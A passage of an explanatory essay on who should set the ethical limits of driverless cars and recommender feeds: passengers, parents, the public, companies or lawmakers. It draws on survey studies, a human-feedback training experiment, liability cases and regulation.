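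The argument depends on Johanna being equally likely to sit in any seat. Someone who always travels alone would die in every such crash under the mandatory rule, but in only half of them if everyone were selfish. The rule reduces total deaths, but it would shift risk from families to commuters who drive alone. However, the example leaves out pedestrians, who have no dial and would gain from a rule that stopped cars from favouring their passengers.

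Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects both proposals. He argues that a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival, and that a mandatory one lets the state do the same to whoever is in the smaller group. He compares the mandatory rule to a "survival lottery" in which doctors kill randomly chosen healthy people for their organs. People would live in fear of such a lottery even if it saved lives overall. He proposes instead a car with no rule for choosing one life over another. But such a car still has to do something. If it always brakes in its lane, its designers know that the person in front will bear the harm, though they have not selected that person for a reason such as age or the size of the group.

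### What people approve of and what they would buy

Surveys suggest that many people would set an autonomous vehicle's ethical limits to favour themselves. For their 2016 study, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan questioned 1,928 Americans in six online surveys in 2015. The study appears with explanatory notes in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save just one pedestrian.

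Participants were less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both for the greater good was 19 out of 100. The median was 50 for a car that would protect them by killing 10 or 20 pedestrians. Another group divided 100 points between algorithms. A car that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

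Average support for a law requiring the sacrifice was also below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, and participants said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car under such a law. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 532 people in Britain and Japan about buying driverless cars. When the question did not mention crash rules, 74% of the British participants and 82% of the Japanese were likely to buy one. If every car had to have the same rule, these figures fell to 47% and 60% even under the most popular rule. About 77% and 79% were willing to buy a car with at least one of the three rules on offer, so Takaguchi and colleagues favour letting buyers choose.

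If driverless cars are much safer, how many people adopt them matters more than the rule the cars follow in a crash. Suppose a million human-driven cars cause 100 deaths a year and a million driverless ones cause 10. If 77% of a million cars are driverless, the total is about 31 deaths a year. If only 47% are, the total is about 58, and 53 of those deaths involve human drivers. Even a crash rule that prevented all the other deaths would leave more than 31.

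That calculation takes the survey answers at face value, but people often don't buy what they say they will. Takaguchi and colleagues also didn't ask whether people would want a driverless car if everyone else could choose a selfish one. Purchase preferences matter less now that people hail robotaxis, and Waymo's passengers use the service without choosing a crash rule.

*Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) examines a compromise in which the car chooses at random whether to sacrifice or protect its user. This would give buyers some protection without always putting them first, but the company would have to tell a bereaved family that the outcome depended on chance.

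Passengers have the strongest claim to set the limits when a choice mainly affects them, such as how sharply the car accelerates on an empty road. Their claim is much weaker for the distance left to a cyclist, although Tesla's driving profiles already give drivers some control over risks to others. In the European Union, the ban on giving people outside the car less protection than people inside would rule out the half of the dial that favours the passenger. Adults who loosen the limits on their own feed have a better claim because they bear most of the harm.

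### The parent

Parents choose for someone else, but they usually know the child better than a platform or a government does. One ten-year-old may enjoy ghost stories that would keep another awake. Parents are also legally responsible for their children, and under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, governments should respect their guidance. The convention ties that guidance to the child's developing abilities, so a parent has less authority over a 17-year-old's feed than over a seven-year-old's.

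Few parents have used parental controls on social media. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. The *Washington Post* reported that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022.

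If 2% of teenagers have a linked account, and the controls halve the number of unsuitable videos those teenagers see, teenagers as a whole will see only about 1% fewer. The reduction would be even smaller if parents who use the controls tend to have children already at low risk. Parents who care may still not use the controls, because some don't know they exist, some prefer to talk to their child, and on Snapchat the teenager has to accept the link. But a platform that relies on parents to switch on a protection will leave most children without it.

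A parent's wishes can also conflict with the child's interests. A teenager who is gay, pregnant or being abused at home may need information that a parent would block, and may be in danger if the parent sees that they searched for it. Other parents are too permissive, or let a child use an adult account because it is easier. Instagram requires under-16s to get a parent's permission to loosen their settings, which helps only if the parent is more careful than the child.

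A platform can give parents control within fixed bounds. If it withholds horror films at a probability of 25%, it might let parents lower that threshold to 5%, but not let them raise the 1% threshold for instructions on self-harm. It could also keep helplines and basic health information available whatever the parent chooses. Someone other than the parent still has to set these bounds.

### The public and the Moral Machine

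Driverless cars and recommender systems affect people who never chose to use them, so there is a democratic case for asking everyone what the limits should be. The largest attempt was the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. It showed visitors a driverless car that was about to kill one of two groups and asked which outcome they preferred. In one example, the brakes have failed, and the car can either kill three elderly people crossing against the signal or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy.

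Each session had 13 such dilemmas. They varied in the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. They also varied in whether those at risk were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were humans or pets, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. The researchers measured each preference by comparing how often visitors spared groups with a given feature and groups without it. For example, if visitors spared the younger group 75% of the time and the older one 25%, the effect of youth would be 50 percentage points.

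Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, after collecting almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Takaguchi and colleagues summarise the strongest preferences as sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People in a "Western" group of countries cared more about the number of lives, while people in an "Eastern" group, which included Japan and China, had a stronger preference for saving pedestrians.

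One objection is that the website made people choose between groups on the basis of personal traits, with no way to say that a trait such as age should not matter. When Bigman and Gray (2020) offered the option of treating groups equally, about 40% of participants took it, although saving the greater number remained the most popular choice. The original sample of 40 million answers is large, but its size doesn't correct for a badly framed question. The visitors were also volunteers rather than a representative sample of each country.

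Framing affects simpler surveys too. When Takaguchi and colleagues asked British participants to imagine a young family member who would often be a passenger, 57% preferred a car that saved its occupants. When the family member would often be a pedestrian, 50% preferred one that saved pedestrians. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues also found, over seven studies, that people's choices depended on whose perspective they took and on whether they decided by intuition or after reflection (*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, 2019). A company could therefore get the public endorsement it wanted by choosing how to frame the question.

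Even a stable majority can be wrong. Bracanović points out that a referendum on capital punishment would not settle whether it is right, and the same applies to a vote on whom a car should hit. A majority might favour sparing the young, but German and EU law forbids cars from acting on that preference. Still, Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, quotes Paulo and Kirchmair's view that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill". If the public doesn't decide, a smaller group will, and its members can be wrong too. Public consent makes a rule legitimate but not necessarily correct, which is why constitutions protect some individual rights against majorities.

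People may give more useful answers about ordinary driving. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, surveyed the British public about a driverless shuttle bus. They analysed 1,502 responses, with agreement on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Investigators must receive the bus's data after a crash | 8.94 |
| The bus should not break road rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
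| The bus should break road rules to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
| The bus should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even if this risks injuring passengers | 6.96 |
| If a collision with another vehicle is unavoidable, the bus should protect its own passengers first | 5.23 |
| The bus should take more risks to make up lost time | 3.39 |

An engineer could use several of these answers to support a tight cap on risks taken to save time, and a priority order that puts avoiding a collision above obeying road markings. The answers give little guidance on how to weigh passengers against other road users, because opinions ranged across the whole scale. The 15 workshop participants also leaned towards a bus that always obeys the rules, contrary to the survey results. Reed and colleagues recruited most respondents through Facebook, so a regulator would need a better sample before relying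 on the averages.

### Training a car on people's judgements

Engineers can train software directly on people's judgements instead of writing a rule based on survey results. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Ethical Decision Head*, using 200 written scenarios in which braking could not prevent a collision. The software could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied the ethical theories involved, picked the more ethical response from pairs.

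A reward model then gave each response a score R that predicted their choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

The chance of preferring A is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when A leads by two points. The driving agent learned from a reward that gave this score a weight of 0.7 and a fixed safety reward a weight of 0.3.

The agent trained with human feedback chose the action that minimised casualties in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Without that feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues report that the agent chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half of the scenarios. They conclude that the raters had rewarded heroism and that the agent had learned to act that way.

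The results don't establish that. The 42.5% describes the agent's choices, and the paper doesn't report how often the raters themselves favoured minimising casualties. The agent also never swerved left, although this was the correct answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice doesn't explain why the agent would swerve right but never left, unless the scenarios put the danger to passengers on one side. Mbrice and colleagues themselves describe the reward model as overfitting to noise in the raters' preferences, which is a training fault.

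Two raters would reveal little about how widely a view is held, even if the training had worked perfectly. If 22% of the population favoured self-sacrifice, two people chosen at random would both favour it about 5% of the time. Complete agreement between them could therefore reflect anything from a minority view to a universal one. Mbrice and colleagues accept that their finding applies only to this pair. A larger group would make the estimate more stable, but the engineers would still decide whose judgements to collect, and a car trained this way could act on the raters' views without anyone having voted for them.

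### The company and its liabilities

Companies know their systems best and can change them fastest. Waymo found its school bus fault by monitoring its own cars and updated the whole fleet in weeks, which a legislature could not have done. Lawmakers also cannot foresee every situation, so engineers will always have to fill gaps in the rules.

Some companies avoid presenting this as a moral choice. When Daimler faced reports in 2016 that its cars would put their occupants first, it denied having made any such decision, according to Autohub, and said it would do what the law and social acceptance allowed. But where the law gives no rule and the public disagrees, someone at the company still has to set the weight that the planning software gives to occupants' safety.

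The case against letting companies set the limits is that they profit from the objective while other people suffer much of the harm. Facebook chose a weaker demotion of harmful posts because a stronger one reduced visits. Public trust in companies is also limited, particularly among older people. Reed and colleagues asked people in a survey whether they would trust technology companies to produce safe driverless buses. The average score was 4.12 out of 10 among those aged 55 to 64 and 6.65 among those aged 18 to 24.

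Legal liability can narrow the gap between a company's interests and everyone else's. Suppose a limit on a feed would cost a platform $50 million a year and prevent 1,000 serious injuries, each worth $1 million in damages. The limit is worth having, since it prevents $1 billion of harm. But if only one injured person in 100 wins compensation, the platform saves $10 million in damages by adopting it. If one in ten wins, it saves $100 million, and the limit becomes profitable.

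Two American juries raised that prospect in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used them since childhood. Half was compensation and half was punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was 70%. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading the public about children's safety and exposing children to harm. The companies said they would appeal, and courts can reduce or overturn such awards.

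Neither sum is large for Meta, which took in about $201 billion in 2025, or $375 million roughly every 16 hours. The Los Angeles case matters more as a precedent, because it was a test for thousands of similar claims. If 2,000 of them each ended in a $6 million award, the total would be $12 billion. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs targeted features such as infinite scroll. Liability for such features gives a platform a reason to change how its feed works, not only to remove individual videos.

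Liability can also make a company withhold too much. A platform that pays when it shows a child a harmful video, but pays nothing when it hides a useful one, has no financial reason to avoid the second mistake. The loss B in the earlier formula for withholding then falls to zero, and so does the threshold. Health advice and recovery stories would be among the first videos the platform hides.

### Who answers for a driverless car

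Drivers have traditionally been responsible for their own mistakes, but a robotaxi has no driver. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, the company behind an approved self-driving system is responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for what the car does while it drives itself. An insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law.

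Responsibility is harder to divide when a human is supposed to supervise. In August 2025, a Miami jury held Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in which one of its cars killed a young woman. The driver had been using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, and was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. A company that expects to pay a third of the damages from such crashes has less reason to prevent them than one that expects to pay the full amount, and punitive damages can make up the difference.

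Making the company pay for every injury would give it a strong reason to prevent crashes, but damages are a poor guide to whom a car should protect. Courts often base compensation partly on lost earnings, so injuring a surgeon costs more than injuring a pensioner. A planner that minimised expected payouts would steer towards the pensioner. Liability therefore has to be combined with a ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

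### The law

Only the law can bind every car and platform at once, which is necessary to escape the prisoner's dilemma. It can also protect pedestrians and children, who aren't party to the contract between a company and its customer. People can vote against a government whose laws they dislike, but they have no such power over an engineering team.

The Bonnefon and Takaguchi surveys suggest that the public would resist a mandatory crash rule, but they did not test rules about ordinary driving, where the British survey found much more agreement. A more serious difficulty is that laws are often slow and vague. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the "(non-)regulation" of dilemmas in Germany's 2021 act, even though that act was ahead of other countries' laws. Lawmakers also tend to leave technical details to regulators, who may depend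 on the companies for information.

However, a law doesn't have to fix every setting. Reed and colleagues build on an earlier proposal for "ethical goal functions", which are mathematical statements of what a community expects from driverless vehicles. The affected communities would help write these functions, a government agency would oversee the process, and the functions could vary between places and change over time. Manufacturers could still offer a sportier or more comfortable mode within them.

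Recommenders could work the same way. A regulator could cap the share of videos children see that are seriously harmful. The platform would choose how to meet the cap, and parents could set stricter limits on horror or swearing. No parent, passenger or engineer could raise the legal cap, but each would still make the choices that are mainly theirs.

Such a cap works only to the extent that the regulator can check compliance. A platform can report a low figure by counting only the videos its classifier recognises, and a car company can leave out the roads where its software performs worst. The regulator therefore needs access to the underlying records, including the weights and thresholds in use and the dates the company changed them.
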